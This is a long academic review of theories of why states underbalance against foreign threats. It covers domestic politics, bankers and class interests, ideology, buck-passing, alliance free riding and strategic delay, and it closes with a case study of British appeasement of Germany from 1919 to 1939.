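David's theory may be hard to test because almost any foreign policy can be described as an attempt to stay in power. If Mengistu had stayed with Washington, one could have said that he needed spare parts for his army's American equipment in order to survive. Barnett and Levy also cite domestic pressure in explaining two quite different policies, Egypt's growing reliance on Moscow after 1967 and the expulsion of 1972. To test the theory, a researcher has to measure the domestic threats before looking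 at what the ruler chose, and say in advance which foreign power could help him against them.

Miller explains the foreign policies of the former Soviet republics partly by the political threats their leaders faced at home. Russia was by far the strongest state in the region, and some Russian politicians talked as if the empire might return, so theories of balancing predict that its neighbours would resist it. Yet Central Asian governments mostly followed pro-Russian policies. The other cause in Miller's account is a country's economic dependence on Russia. He expects strong alignment with Russia when both domestic threats and dependence are high, moderate alignment when only one is high, and an independent or even anti-Russian policy when both are low. Miller kept the same two causes in a later book, and he also wrote on the subject with Arkady Toritsyn.

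He tested these predictions on Uzbekistan and Ukraine between 1991 and 2001. Uzbekistan's president, Islam Karimov, put stability first until about 1995 and then sought more independence from Russia. This fits the theory because by then he had banned or driven out most of the organized opposition. Ukraine looked to the West until 1997 and then drifted slowly back toward Russia. The drift began three years before the scandal that gave President Leonid Kuchma a strong domestic reason to turn to Moscow, so the scandal cannot have started it. In November 2000, secret recordings implicated Kuchma in the disappearance of a journalist, protesters demanded his resignation and Western governments kept their distance. He signed cooperation agreements with Vladimir Putin in February 2001.

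Miller's sample of two countries over ten years is small, and leaving out Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania makes it less persuasive. He excludes them because they had become working democracies, where the conditions for internal threats did not exist. This follows the limits David set on the theory. But the three countries also depended heavily on Russian energy, and with few internal threats and high dependence, Miller's framework would have predicted a moderate alignment with Russia. They turned firmly to the West instead, so including them would have counted against the framework.

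Uzbekistan after 1995 is also a problem for the theory that domestic danger pushes a ruler toward Moscow. In February 1999 bombs went off in Tashkent in what the government called an attempt to kill Karimov. Within three months he had let Uzbekistan's membership of a Russian-led security treaty lapse and joined a group of states that wanted more distance from Russia, although the theory predicts that he would move closer to it. His actions in 2005 did fit the theory. After his troops killed hundreds of people at Andijan in May and the United States called for an inquiry, he ordered American forces to leave their air base in the country, and in November he signed an alliance with Russia.

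The difference may be that in 1999 Karimov blamed Islamist militants, whom the Americans could also help him fight, while in 2005 Western governments were criticizing how he held on to power. If so, David's question about which outside power will keep a ruler in office works better than Miller's simpler measure of whether internal threats are high or low. But answering David's question requires more judgment from the researcher, which brings back some of the risk of fitting the explanation to the result.

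Larger samples can reduce that risk. *Threats at Home and Abroad* (2021), by Jessica Edry, Jesse Johnson and Brett Ashley Leeds, uses a larger sample and treats civil war and interstate war as separate dangers that might each lead a state to form alliances. Such a study can show whether domestic threats affect alliances across many countries, but a new alliance may also strengthen a country against its foreign enemies, as Ethiopia's alliance with the Soviet Union did. A study connecting rulers' fears with underbalancing would also have to measure whether their armies were adequate.

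The strongest evidence against the theory would be rulers who face frequent plots, have no urgent foreign threat or generous patron, and still give independent-minded officers more money, training and freedom. One such ruler might have misjudged his officers, but many would make it hard to maintain that rulers put their own survival first.

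## Groups that gain when the state does not respond

A secure, united and well-informed government can still do little about a foreign danger because the people who put it in office don't want it to do more. Schweller treats domestic politics mainly as an obstacle to countering a threat. Other political scientists think domestic politics also determines the government's goals, so a weak response may be what the winning side wanted.

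Narizny (2007), in *The Political Economy of Grand Strategy*, starts from the premise that any foreign policy benefits some groups in a country at the expense of others. When groups with different interests gather in opposing parties, each party chooses leaders who share the priorities of its main voters and donors. The leaders may hold these priorities sincerely. For example, a minister may have risen in his party because he believes that low taxes keep the country strong.

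If this is right, two outcomes are possible that Schweller's theory does not predict. A united elite can respond too weakly because its supporters gain from restraint, and an election can change the response while leaving the country as divided as before.

### Bankers and the risk of war

Kirshner (2007), in *Appeasing Bankers*, argues that financiers care above all about economic stability and therefore dread war. Governments usually pay for wars with higher taxes, debt and inflation. Lee, Florea and Blarel (2019) explain in *Opening the Black Box of Finance* that, on Kirshner's account, all three are especially costly for finance. Inflation, for example, reduces the value of money that banks have lent. A crisis can do damage before any fighting starts, because investors sell the currency. Bankers therefore urge caution, and a government that needs their loans has reason to listen. Kirshner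 thinks this caution worked against the national interest in interwar France, but he finds the same preference among bankers in other countries.

When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, British bankers had a strong political reason to back Margaret Thatcher, who was their ally and might have lost office over a defeat. Kirshner finds that they did not. This is good evidence about what bankers want, although British banks had lent Argentina a great deal and may have been worried about those particular loans.

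It is weaker evidence about what governments do, since Thatcher sent the fleet anyway. American financiers opposed the war with Spain in 1898, and the United States still fought it. In Japan, the finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, tried to hold down military spending. Army rebels murdered him in February 1936, and spending then rose steeply. Kirshner's theory therefore needs a further condition about when a government depends on bankers enough to follow their advice. The advice may also be good, as Takahashi's was.

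Lee and colleagues doubt that finance has a single preference. They studied donations by large American financial firms to congressional candidates in the 2002 elections. Firms with more exposure to developing countries were more likely to favour candidates who had voted for military intervention there. Such firms face higher risks from default, expropriation and civil war, which intervention may reduce. One of them, FleetBoston, had owned $6 billion of Argentine debt. But intervening in a weak country is much less expensive than confronting a strong one, so the finding does little to weaken Kirshner's argument about great-power rivals.

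If a country's leaders all trusted their bankers, Schweller would count the leaders' unity as an advantage in responding to a threat, while Kirshner would expect a weak response. If Kirshner is right, the response should strengthen if the government finds a way to finance itself without the bankers, even if its leaders are no more united.

### Who pays for rearmament

In *Both Guns and Butter, or Neither* (2003), Narizny argues that a major arms programme usually requires more progressive taxes and more government interference in the economy. Both hurt the upper classes most, and the effects can outlast the danger. He therefore expects conservative governments facing a sharp rise in threat to be more inclined than left-wing ones to rely on allies or make concessions instead of arming. As Morrow (1993) points out in *Arms versus allies*, a country that wants an ally has to give up interests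 that conflict with the ally's, but the people who object to this are often not the people who would pay a steep income tax.

Narizny tested the argument on eight periods in Britain, France and the United States between 1895 and 1986. He found that in all but one, left-wing governments did more to strengthen the military than conservatives did.

One of these periods is the United States from 1948 to 1960. American defence spending reached about 14 percent of national output in 1953, after the Democrat Harry Truman's build-up for the Korean War. The Republican Dwight Eisenhower cut it to about 9 percent by 1960, but spending would have fallen under either party because the war ended in July 1953. Late 1957 allows a better comparison. The Soviet Union had just launched the first satellite, and many Democrats wanted a large increase in spending, but Eisenhower approved much less than they asked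 for. This fits Narizny's theory, but Eisenhower was largely right, since the Soviet lead in missiles that his critics feared did not exist. The theory predicts which party will spend less, but a researcher still has to show that the lower spending was inadequate.

Ronald Reagan is a difficulty for the argument that the rich oppose rearmament because they would be taxed for it. He was a conservative who greatly enlarged the military build-up that Jimmy Carter had begun, but he also cut income taxes and borrowed to cover the deficit. If the rich can lend the government money at interest rather than pay it in tax, they have much less reason to oppose rearmament.

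In 1909 Britain's Liberal chancellor, David Lloyd George, proposed higher taxes on large incomes and land to pay for battleships and old-age pensions. The Conservatives had demanded more battleships than the government first planned, but their majority in the House of Lords rejected the budget. Many of them wanted to raise the money from tariffs instead. This supports Narizny's view that class interests drive quarrels over rearmament, but it also suggests that conservatives may look for a tax that falls on other people before they turn to appeasement. Williams and Whitten (2011), in *Buttery Guns and Welfare Hawks*, add that governments can use military spending as a disguised form of welfare, which makes the role of ideology more complicated than left against right.

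Narizny's and Schweller's predictions differ for the imaginary republic with a landowners' party and a workers' party. Suppose the landowners govern alone with a majority of sixty. Schweller would expect them to respond much more strongly than a coalition with a majority of three. Narizny would expect them to raise what they could from a sales tax, then seek an ally or a bargain with the neighbour. If the workers' party later won by the same margin, Narizny would expect it to tax land and build a larger army, although the country would be no more united.

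### Exporters and industries that compete with imports

In *The Political Economy of Grand Strategy* (2007), Narizny also considers what the members of each coalition produce and where they sell it. Carter's review describes the history of Britain and the United States from the mid-nineteenth to the mid-twentieth century as something of a critical test. American power grew and British power declined, so realists would expect American policy to become more aggressive and British policy less so. Narizny expects policy to vary with the party in office, and Carter thinks the record strongly supports Narizny. British Liberals, for instance, became more imperialist from the early 1880s, despite Britain's relative decline, because manufacturers had come to depend more on markets in poorer regions. Carter notes a few exceptions, including Lord Salisbury. Salisbury is a large exception because he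 was prime minister for more than thirteen years.

Lobell, in *The Challenge of Hegemony* (2003), divides the economy into two camps. Exporters and international banks gain from open trade and want cooperation with foreign powers and low military spending. Industries that compete with imports want tariffs and favour a harder line, as do groups that depend on the empire or the armed forces. The trade policies of a declining power's challengers help determine which camp prevails, because exporters gain wealth and influence when a challenger keeps its markets open and are weakened when it closes them. Rowe, in *World Economic Expansion and National Security in Pre–World War I Europe*, similarly argues that changes in the costs and risks of trade redistribute income and allow new coalitions to form.

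Spain from 1621 to 1640 is Lobell's case of a declining power that chose to punish its challengers. Its twelve-year truce with the Dutch expired in 1621. The Spanish king also ruled Portugal, whose trade in Asia had suffered badly from Dutch competition, and Portuguese trade interests pressed him not to renew the truce. Their pressure helps explain why Spain went back to war and imposed an embargo on Dutch shipping. By Schweller's measures, Spain's response should have been weak, because the monarchy was a collection of kingdoms with their own laws and taxes. Schweller's theory does better at explaining why Spain could not keep fighting on the same scale. When the king's chief minister, the Count-Duke of Olivares, tried to make the other kingdoms share Castile's burden, he helped provoke the revolts of Catalonia and Portugal in 1640.

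Lobell's theory thus predicts that the response will change when one camp replaces the other, even if the country remains just as fragmented. Some evidence also links trade to threat perception. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Michael Flynn and Benjamin Fordham, who found that American legislators tied to import-competing industries were more likely to emphasize dangers abroad. *The Return of Geoeconomics*, an opinion essay in The National Interest, describes a similar division over trade with China, with Wall Street, Apple and Walmart on one side and Detroit and Pittsburgh on the other. German firms that bought Russian gas had a comparable stake in good relations with Moscow.

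### Choosing enemies by ideology

In *Ideologies and International Relations*, an essay based on his 2005 and 2012 books, Mark Haas (2012) uses political beliefs rather than economic interests to explain how leaders choose enemies. He defines an ideology as leaders' preferences for ordering the political world, such as whether a country should be democratic or authoritarian. The further a foreign regime's principles are from their own, the more leaders expect it to become hostile eventually, even if it is cooperating now. They also fear that its success will encourage people at home who want the same system. Leaders who share a foreign regime's principles tend to trust it, sometimes even when it is strong enough to hurt them.

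One of Haas's examples is the enormous economic and military aid that the Soviet Union gave China in the 1950s. He cites internal documents as evidence that shared communism was a key motive. By 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border, so Moscow had helped to arm a dangerous neighbour. Neither a divided society nor a weak government explains why it did so. The aid was not strictly underbalancing, though, because China was not threatening the Soviet Union when it began. The two countries also had a realist reason to cooperate, since the United States was their common enemy. The later split is hard for Haas to explain, because both countries remained communist. He could say that they had come to disagree about what communism required, but to test that he would have to measure their disagreement before they became enemies.

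Haas's account also helps explain why so few states opposed American power after 1991. Britain, Germany and Japan were liberal democracies and expected another liberal democracy not to harm them. In 2003 the British prime minister Tony Blair said there was "no more dangerous theory in international politics" than that other powers should balance America. Shared liberalism could explain why democracies held back, whether they were united or divided, but it cannot explain why China did.

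Haas finds that factions in one country often see different enemies. Reformers in Muslim-majority countries, for example, tend to be less hostile to the United States than their domestic opponents are. Schweller would call this a lack of elite consensus and expect a weaker response, whereas Haas would expect policy to follow whichever faction governs. Iran's reformist president Mohammad Khatami, elected in 1997, sought better relations with the West, while Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, elected in 2005, was openly confrontational. However, the United States had invaded two of Iran's neighbours in the meantime, so the threat to Iran had also changed.

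Haas (2021), in *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?*, adds that how willing ideological enemies are to ally against a shared threat depends partly on how vulnerable their regimes are to ideological change at home. British and French conservatives who feared communism, for instance, resisted an alliance with the Soviet Union in the 1930s. Schweller expects insecure governments to avoid taxes and conscription, but a government that fears only its potential ally's ideology could refuse the alliance and still build up its own arms.

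### Whether interests yield to danger

A realist can accept most of this but argue that such interests matter only while the danger is uncertain. Landowners will pay a land tax if they would otherwise lose the land. Haas himself says that ideological rivals have often cooperated when they had strong enough reasons. Republican France allied with the Russian tsar in 1894, and Winston Churchill, a lifelong anticommunist, promised to help the Soviet Union on the day Germany invaded it in 1941. Bellin (2025), in *Comity, Rivalry, and the Real Drivers of War*, uses the First World War to warn against reducing the rivalry between the United States and China to ideology.

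The Korean War supports the realists. In April 1950 Truman's advisers proposed a large military build-up, but he hesitated over the cost. North Korea invaded the South in June, and American defence spending almost quadrupled between fiscal years 1950 and 1953. Truman was president for nearly all of this period, and a change in his supporters' economic interests cannot explain so large an increase.

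Underbalancing mostly concerns the years before a danger becomes plain, and once it is plain, it may be too late to arm. People who would have to pay for rearmament also have a reason to demand more proof that it is necessary. Narizny, in *The Political Economy of Alignment* (2003), found that British parties took opposing positions on alignment in Europe between 1905 and 1939 even when the threat was high. A realist might answer that the threat looks higher in hindsight than it did to the parties at the time.

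To settle this, a researcher would first have to establish how serious the danger looked at the time, for example from intelligence estimates, and then examine what the parties wanted. If the realists are right, the parties' proposed defence budgets should converge as the estimates get worse. If Narizny is right, the gap should remain, or the parties should agree on the weapons but keep fighting over the taxes. Cabinet papers could show whether ministers who opposed rearmament privately expected an attack. Lobbying records would be less useful because, as Lee and colleagues note, firms don't need to lobby a government that already shares their interests.

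Elections held while the foreign threat is fairly steady offer another test, and Taiwan's 2008 elections nearly fit that description. The Kuomintang, which had strong support among businesses that had invested in China, won 81 of the 113 seats in parliament, and its candidate, Ma Ying-jeou, won the presidency. His predecessor had faced a hostile parliament for eight years, so by Schweller's measures the new government was much better placed to arm against China's growing forces. Ma had promised to spend 3 percent of national output on defence, but the share fell to about 2 percent during his presidency, and in 2010 his government signed a trade agreement with Beijing. Lobell would predict this, although Ma could say that he was reducing the danger by improving relations. Defence spending had also fallen for much of the period before 2008, so the change of party explains the trade agreement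 better than the low defence budget.

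## Governments that hold back deliberately

Taiwan may have kept its defence budget low partly because it expected American help. A government that reasons this way may see the danger clearly and decide to let another state deal with it, or to deal with it later. It need not be divided, afraid of its own officers or dependent on exporters.

Structural realism is compatible with both choices, but also with their opposites. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, point out that Waltz expects either of two errors when there are several great powers. States may follow a reckless ally into war because their own security depends on it, as Waltz thought they did in 1914. Christensen and Snyder call this chain-ganging. Or states may pass the buck, as in the 1930s. Waltz's theory does not predict which error a given country will make. Christensen and Snyder propose predicting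 this from whether governments believe that attack or defence has the advantage.

### Leaving the fight to another state

A general who expects entrenched defenders to stop a much larger army has two reasons to stay out of a war between an aggressor and a neighbour. The neighbour can probably hold out alone, and even if it loses, the aggressor will have lost so many men and used up so many shells that the general's fresh army will be in a better position than before. But if he expects attackers to win within weeks, he has to help his ally at once, even if the ally started the quarrel, because staying out could soon leave him facing a larger aggressor alone.

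Christensen and Snyder compare Russia in 1914 with the Soviet Union in 1939. In 1910 the Russian military attaché in Berlin told his French colleague that Russia would attack only after it had fully mobilized, about two weeks behind France. Soon afterwards Russian planners began to fear that Germany would rout the French in the opening battles and then turn east. So in August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before its forces were ready, and lost an army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg.

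In 1939 the Soviet Union again expected to fight Germany eventually and had reason to delay the war for two or three years while its forces improved, but this time it stood aside. General D. G. Pavlov had come back from the Spanish Civil War and convinced Stalin that massed tanks could not win quick victories, and Stalin expected France and Britain to hold out for a long time. When France collapsed in 1940, Stalin asked, "Couldn't they put up any resistance at all?", according to Nikita Khrushchev.

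Stalin faced no domestic opposition, so his neutrality in 1939 is good evidence that a united state can pass the buck. It is weaker evidence that beliefs about defence determined his choice. Germany declared war on Russia in 1914, so the tsar's generals could choose only how soon and how hard to attack. In 1939 Hitler offered Stalin eastern Poland and a free hand in much of the Baltic region in return for neutrality. Stalin might have accepted that offer even if he had had less confidence in the French army.

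The case of Britain in the First World War avoids this problem because Britain fought the same enemy in the same years as France and Russia, but from behind the English Channel. It began with an expeditionary force of about four divisions and left most of the early fighting to its allies. Some British leaders hoped to have the strongest army of all when peace was negotiated. Britain gave up this approach only in 1916, when France was close to exhaustion. The best-protected of the three allies thus relied most on the others to fight, as Christensen and Snyder's theory predicts.

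Governments may calculate carefully from a false premise, and Christensen and Snyder think they did so before both world wars. In 1914 most of them overrated attack, and in the 1930s they overrated defence. Leaving France to stop Germany alone was reasonable for anyone who believed France could do it. It was still underbalancing by Schweller's strict definition, because Germany could not be appeased and France could not stop it alone. Deliberate restraint therefore explains some cases of underbalancing, as well as excusing others.

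Richey (2020), in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, applies the theory to America's Asian allies and expects the rivalry between the United States and China to give them fewer chances to hedge between the two. Waltz thought that two superpowers could not pass the buck, because no smaller ally could face the opposing superpower alone. But the smaller allies can still pass the buck to their own superpower.

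### Free riding inside an alliance

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, treat an alliance's military strength as a public good. If it deters an attack, every member is safer, even one that paid nothing, and protecting one more country often adds little to the cost. Each government stops buying defence when another unit would cost more than it is worth to that government, ignoring the benefit to its allies.

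Suppose a two-member alliance has a total defence of D units, and each unit costs 1. Another unit is worth 10/D to the large ally and 2/D to the small one, so each unit is worth less than the one before. On its own, the large ally would buy 10 units, because at that point another unit is worth exactly what it costs. The small ally on its own would buy 2.

In the alliance, the large ally still wants a total of 10 units. Once it has bought them, another unit is worth only 0.2 to the small ally, so the small ally buys nothing. If the small ally kept its original 2 units, the large ally would cut its own purchase to 8. The small ally would then have five times the defence it would have bought alone, so it would cut too. The only stable outcome is that the large ally buys 10 and the small one buys none.

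Ten units are too few for the alliance as a whole. Another would cost 1 but be worth 1.2 to the allies together, 1 to the large ally and 0.2 to the small one. The joint value of a further unit is 12/D, which equals the cost when D is 12, so the best total is 12. Neither ally will buy the last two units alone, but both would gain if they split the cost five to one, in proportion to each one's benefit. Olson and Zeckhauser recommend sharing the costs of additional forces this way.

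The alliance falls only two units short because one member values defence enough to pay for nearly all of it. Five small allies would do much worse. Each would want a total of only 2 units, so together they would stop at 2, a fifth of the 10 that would be best for the group. This would happen even if all five governments were united and well informed. Coalitions without a dominant member should therefore be much more prone to underbalancing than alliances led by a superpower.

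The small ally in the first example is not underbalancing, since its effort is not needed as long as the large ally pays, but it is betting that the large ally will stay. If the large ally leaves, the small one will need some years to build even its 2 units. Olson and Zeckhauser explain that a threat to leave unless the small ally pays is hard to believe, because the large ally values the common defence more and would hurt itself more by withholding its share.

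Olson and Zeckhauser also describe conditions under which free riding weakens. In an all-out war, a government may want all the defence it can get, so help from an ally does not replace its own effort. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while the United States was mobilizing. A country may also want forces for purposes its allies do not share. In 1964 Portugal, one of the poorest members of NATO, was fighting an independence movement in Angola and spent 7.7 percent of its national product on defence, second only to the United States. They draw the odd conclusion that allies who distrust each other may keep larger forces, because each also wants some protection against the others.

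Olson and Zeckhauser tested their theory of alliances on NATO's figures for 1964 and found a rank correlation of 0.49 between the size of a member's economy and the share of it spent on defence. This is moderate support, since countries such as Portugal clearly had other reasons for their spending.

### Waiting for a better moment

A government can leave the burden of countering a threat to its own successors instead of to another state. Savic and Shirkey (2017), in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, think that states leave it to their successors more often. A government may want to save its money for a larger effort when the danger is closer. It may already be modernizing its forces, or hope to learn whether the rival is dangerous at all. It may also wait because arming now is sure to cost money, while the attack may never come.

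In *In the Shadow of Power*, Powell (1999) used game theory to model how states would respond to threats if each were a single rational decision-maker with no domestic politics. He found that many common claims about such states fail when modelled. The states in his models often wait or bandwagon, and balance much less often. If so, the absence of balancing is not a sign that something is wrong at home, though Schweller's argument tends to treat it as one. But Powell's result means only that balancing is the best choice under few of the conditions he modelled, and those few may have been common in history. Savic and Shirkey cite Joseph Parent and Sebastian Rosato's view that great powers almost always balance, but reply that the 1930s fit it poorly.

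Edelstein (2017), in *Over the Horizon*, argues that leaders also put off dealing with distant threats partly because they hope to gain from cooperation in the meantime. *Why Great Powers Procrastinate*, the Takshashila Institution's review of the book, explains that rising and established powers often have opposite time horizons. A patient rising power hides its strength and avoids provoking others, and an established power with pressing problems readily cooperates with it. Edelstein describes Britain in the 1920s as too focused on short-term economic troubles to address the potential long-term threat from Germany.

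The British policy was easy to defend when it began. In the 1920s Germany had an army of 100,000 men and a foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, who worked within the existing treaties, and Hitler was a minor politician. Heavy spending against a danger that might never appear would have been wasteful. But short horizons are not always in a country's interest. A prime minister who expects to leave office in four years can take the credit for trade and leave the danger to a successor. This delay is deliberate, but it belongs with the domestic explanations because it serves the prime minister, while the country would be better off with a leader who looked further ahead.

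To see when waiting is the better choice, suppose a government can fight a rival now, alongside a threatened neighbour, or in two years. Its forces have a strength of 60, the neighbour's 40 and the rival's 100. Assume for simplicity that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength. If the government waits, its forces will grow to 110, but the rival may attack the neighbour in the meantime. If the neighbour falls, the rival gains the neighbour's army, mines and factories, and its strength rises to 220.

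| | Own side | Rival | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Wait, and the neighbour survives | 150 | 100 | 60% |
| Wait, and the neighbour falls | 110 | 220 | 33% |

Waiting improves a government's odds only if its side grows by a larger proportion than the rival's. In the last row, the government has nearly doubled its own army but lost its ally, so its side has grown by only a tenth, while the rival has more than doubled in strength.

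Uncertainty about the rival's aims makes waiting more attractive, even if the neighbour falls as a result. Suppose that independence is worth 100 to the government and that a war does 20 worth of damage whoever wins. Fighting now, with an even chance of winning, is worth 30. Fighting after the neighbour has fallen, with about a one-in-three chance, is worth only about 13. But the rival may want nothing beyond the neighbour, in which case the government that waited keeps its independence without a war. Waiting is the better choice if the chance that the rival will stop there is above about 19 percent. A clear-sighted government could therefore knowingly let its position get much worse for a one-in-five chance of peace. It would need better odds if it also cared what happened to the neighbour. If the rival is unappeasable, waiting reduces the value the government can expect by more than half.

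Stalin's wait turned out much like the case in the last row. Between his pact with Hitler in August 1939 and the German invasion in June 1941, the Red Army grew enormously. But Germany conquered France and most of western Europe in the same period, so it could send the bulk of its army east. The Soviet Union survived, but the war killed about 27 million of its people.

Savic and Shirkey add that a government can wait more safely when it knows how strong the rival is, because it can build a force of the right size and then see what the rival does. A government that is sure of the rival's hostility but not of its strength cannot tell how much to build or how many allies it needs. They conclude that uncertainty about capabilities causes more trouble than uncertainty about intentions, contrary to what many realists assume. The conclusion holds only for a government willing to pay for the force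 before it knows whether it will need it, and many governments wait to avoid that expense.

Their claim that delay tempts states more than buck-passing does has less support. Their formal model assumes that responding sooner is better, and they discuss the advantages of delay only outside the model. The claim therefore rests mostly on their study of Britain and France, which hoped that rearmament would put them in a better position in 1940 than in 1936 or 1938. Even there, the two motives are hard to separate, because France was waiting for Britain to arm as well as for its own factories to produce weapons.

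### Telling restraint from obstruction

A small defence budget looks the same from outside whether ministers wanted it or parliament forced it on them, but their private papers should differ. Ministers who are holding back deliberately are likely to write about foreign armies, such as how long an ally can resist, and about when their own new aircraft will be ready. If domestic politics is holding them back, they are likely to write that they need more and cannot get it, and there should be traces of larger requests that the finance ministry or the party managers cut.

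Some papers would support both explanations. Savic and Shirkey themselves mention difficult domestic politics as one reason a state may benefit from delay. An insecure government also has more to gain from leaving the cost to an ally, as Barnett and Levy's study of Egypt suggests. In such cases, the researcher has to ask what the ministers would have done with a safe majority, and an archive can provide only indirect evidence of that.

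Officials may also misrepresent their reasons, even in secret. During the Munich crisis of September 1938, the French chief of staff, Maurice Gamelin, warned French politicians that an attack on Germany's western fortifications would be "a modernized Somme", but he told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that a joint offensive was sure to succeed. Christensen and Snyder infer that French faith in the defence was often a rationalization for passing the buck. The British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart likewise first decided that Britain should not send a large army to the continent, and only later developed his ideas about why defenders would win. Researchers can look for such rationalizations by comparing what an official told different audiences and checking whether his assessment came before the policy it supported.

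A government's actions during the delay are harder to fake. If it is buying time, its weapons orders should rise soon after it decides to wait, as fast as the supply of skilled workers and machine tools allows. Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy argue that Britain appeased Germany to gain time in this way. A government that is passing the buck has no need to arm, so idle factories do not prove obstruction. But it does need to know whether its ally can do the job, so it will probably study the ally's army closely and become alarmed if that army weakens. A government that cuts its forces without asking who will replace them is probably not following a strategy.

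The timing of policy changes can also help distinguish deliberate restraint from domestic obstruction. Deliberate restraint should end when alliances or military forces change, even if nothing changes at home, while obstruction should end after an election, a new coalition or a bargain over taxes, even if the danger abroad stays the same. France refused to fight for Czechoslovakia in 1938, when Germany's western fortifications had 517 bunkers, and went to war for Poland a year later, when they had 11,283. Christensen and Snyder attribute this shift to Britain, which had offered no help in 1938 but by the following summer had guaranteed Poland and was enlarging its army. Édouard Daladier was the French prime minister both times, so a change of government cannot be the reason. But French opinion had turned against Germany after it occupied Prague in March 1939, so conditions at home had changed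 too.

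## Whether Britain appeased Germany from weakness or to gain time

Britain gave way to Germany over the Rhineland in 1936 and over Austria and Czechoslovakia in 1938, and it was rearming the whole time. Scholars who think the government was playing for time can cite the rearmament as evidence, but it was late and small, which fits the view that domestic politics made the government weak.

### From the Ten Year Rule to the guarantee of Poland

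In August 1919 the Cabinet told the armed services to assume that the British Empire would fight no great war for ten years. In 1928 Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, persuaded the Cabinet to restart the ten years of this Ten Year Rule every day. The Cabinet dropped the rule in March 1932, after Japan had invaded Manchuria, but added that this did not justify higher spending without regard to the state of the economy.

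Hitler took office in January 1933. That November the British Cabinet set up the Defence Requirements Committee, which included the three chiefs of staff and the heads of the Treasury and the Foreign Office. In its report of February 1934, the committee named Germany as the "ultimate potential enemy" and asked for more than £70 million over five years to repair the worst deficiencies. Neville Chamberlain, the chancellor of the Exchequer, reduced the total to about £50 million. He cut the army's share from £40 million to £20 million and gave the air force more squadrons at home than the committee had requested.

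Ministers were nervous about voters. In October 1933 Labour overturned a Conservative majority of more than 14,000 at a by-election in East Fulham, after a campaign partly about disarmament. In June 1935 the organizers of the Peace Ballot, an unofficial poll, announced that 11.6 million people had taken part. Despite the poll's name, 6.8 million of them favoured military action against an aggressor if necessary and only 2.4 million opposed it. Before the election of November 1935, the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, promised to repair the country's defences but also promised "no great armaments". His government won a majority of more than 200 seats.

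Larger programmes followed in March 1936 and February 1937, when the government said it might spend £1,500 million over five years and borrow up to £400 million of it. Chamberlain became prime minister in May 1937. In a review that December, Thomas Inskip, the minister for the coordination of defence, ranked protection from air attack first and fighting alongside continental allies last. After Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, the Cabinet dropped its rule that rearmament must not interfere with normal trade.

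Defence spending as a share of national income rose roughly as follows:

| | 1933 | 1934 | 1935 | 1936 | 1937 | 1938 | 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 21% |
| Germany | 3% | 6% | 8% | 13% | 13% | 17% | 23% |

Estimates of military spending differ, especially for Germany, which hid much of its early spending by paying with bills drawn on a dummy company. The 1939 figures include four months of war. Before the war began, Britain had planned to spend more than £600 million on defence in the financial year from April 1939, over a tenth of national income.

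In September 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia that contained most of the country's fortifications. On 30 September Chamberlain and the French prime minister agreed at Munich that Germany could annex it. German troops occupied Prague on 15 March 1939. On 31 March Britain guaranteed Poland's independence, and in April it introduced conscription. It declared war on 3 September, two days after Germany invaded Poland.

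### Four explanations

Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time*, reject the traditional view that British ministers naively hoped to satisfy Hitler. They distinguish three uses for appeasement. A government can try to remove a rival's grievances for good, calm a lesser enemy so that it can concentrate on a greater one, or buy time to arm and find allies. They argue that Britain was mainly buying time. On their account, ministers understood the Nazi danger and did not expect concessions to prevent an eventual war. The ministers thought the military balance had already moved in Germany's favour by the Rhineland crisis of 1936, and that rearmament would reverse it by the end of the decade.

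The report of February 1934 is good evidence that the government saw the danger early. It is harder to reconcile with the rest of the argument, because two years after the committee named Germany as the enemy, Britain was spending only about 4 percent of its national income on defence, while Germany was spending about 13 percent.

Schweller attributes this slowness to what he calls "the trade-off between internal and external stability". According to E-International Relations' review of his book, he argues that ministers put the British social and political order first, and that after the Depression the public wanted money for social programmes. He adds that the elite split even after agreeing that Germany was a threat. One faction wanted more active appeasement, and the other followed Churchill in calling for an alliance with France and the Soviet Union.

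The first half of this explanation is better than the second. Churchill held no office between 1929 and September 1939, and only about thirty Conservatives abstained when the House of Commons voted on Munich, enough to embarrass the government but not to block it. Chamberlain had also made his circle more united. In November 1937 Lord Halifax told Hitler that Britain would not oppose changes in Austria, Czechoslovakia or Danzig if they came about without force. As The New York Review of Books recounts, Chamberlain soon removed Robert Vansittart, an opponent of appeasement, as head of the Foreign Office, and Halifax replaced Anthony Eden as foreign secretary. Eden left mainly over policy toward Italy, but by the spring of 1938 the people making British policy mostly agreed. The government's majority also made it secure by Schweller's measure.

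Peter Trubowitz and Peter Harris argue in *When states appease* (2014) that Chamberlain had to reduce the risk of German expansion while he faced strong partisan and electoral reasons to spend at home. Appeasement let him do both, because a less hostile Germany would require fewer British weapons. This explanation does not require the government to be divided or close to falling. It fits Chamberlain's career well, since he had made his name as a reforming minister of health and had spent years as chancellor restoring the public finances. It also explains why he kept looking for a settlement even though he had a majority of more than 200. An election was due by the end of 1940, and he wanted his record in office to include achievements other than rearmament.

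### The Treasury and the City

Kirshner's theory that financiers dread war makes the City of London, the country's financial centre, and the Treasury relevant to appeasement. British banks had reason to want good relations with Germany, where tens of millions of pounds of their loans had been frozen since the banking crisis of 1931. The clearest sign of the City's influence came in April 1937, when Chamberlain proposed a new tax on the growth of business profits to help pay for rearmament. Share prices fell, financiers and industrialists protested, and he gave up the plan within about six weeks. But the government went on rearming and replaced the plan with a flat 5 percent tax on profits, so the City had changed who would pay without obviously changing how much the government spent.

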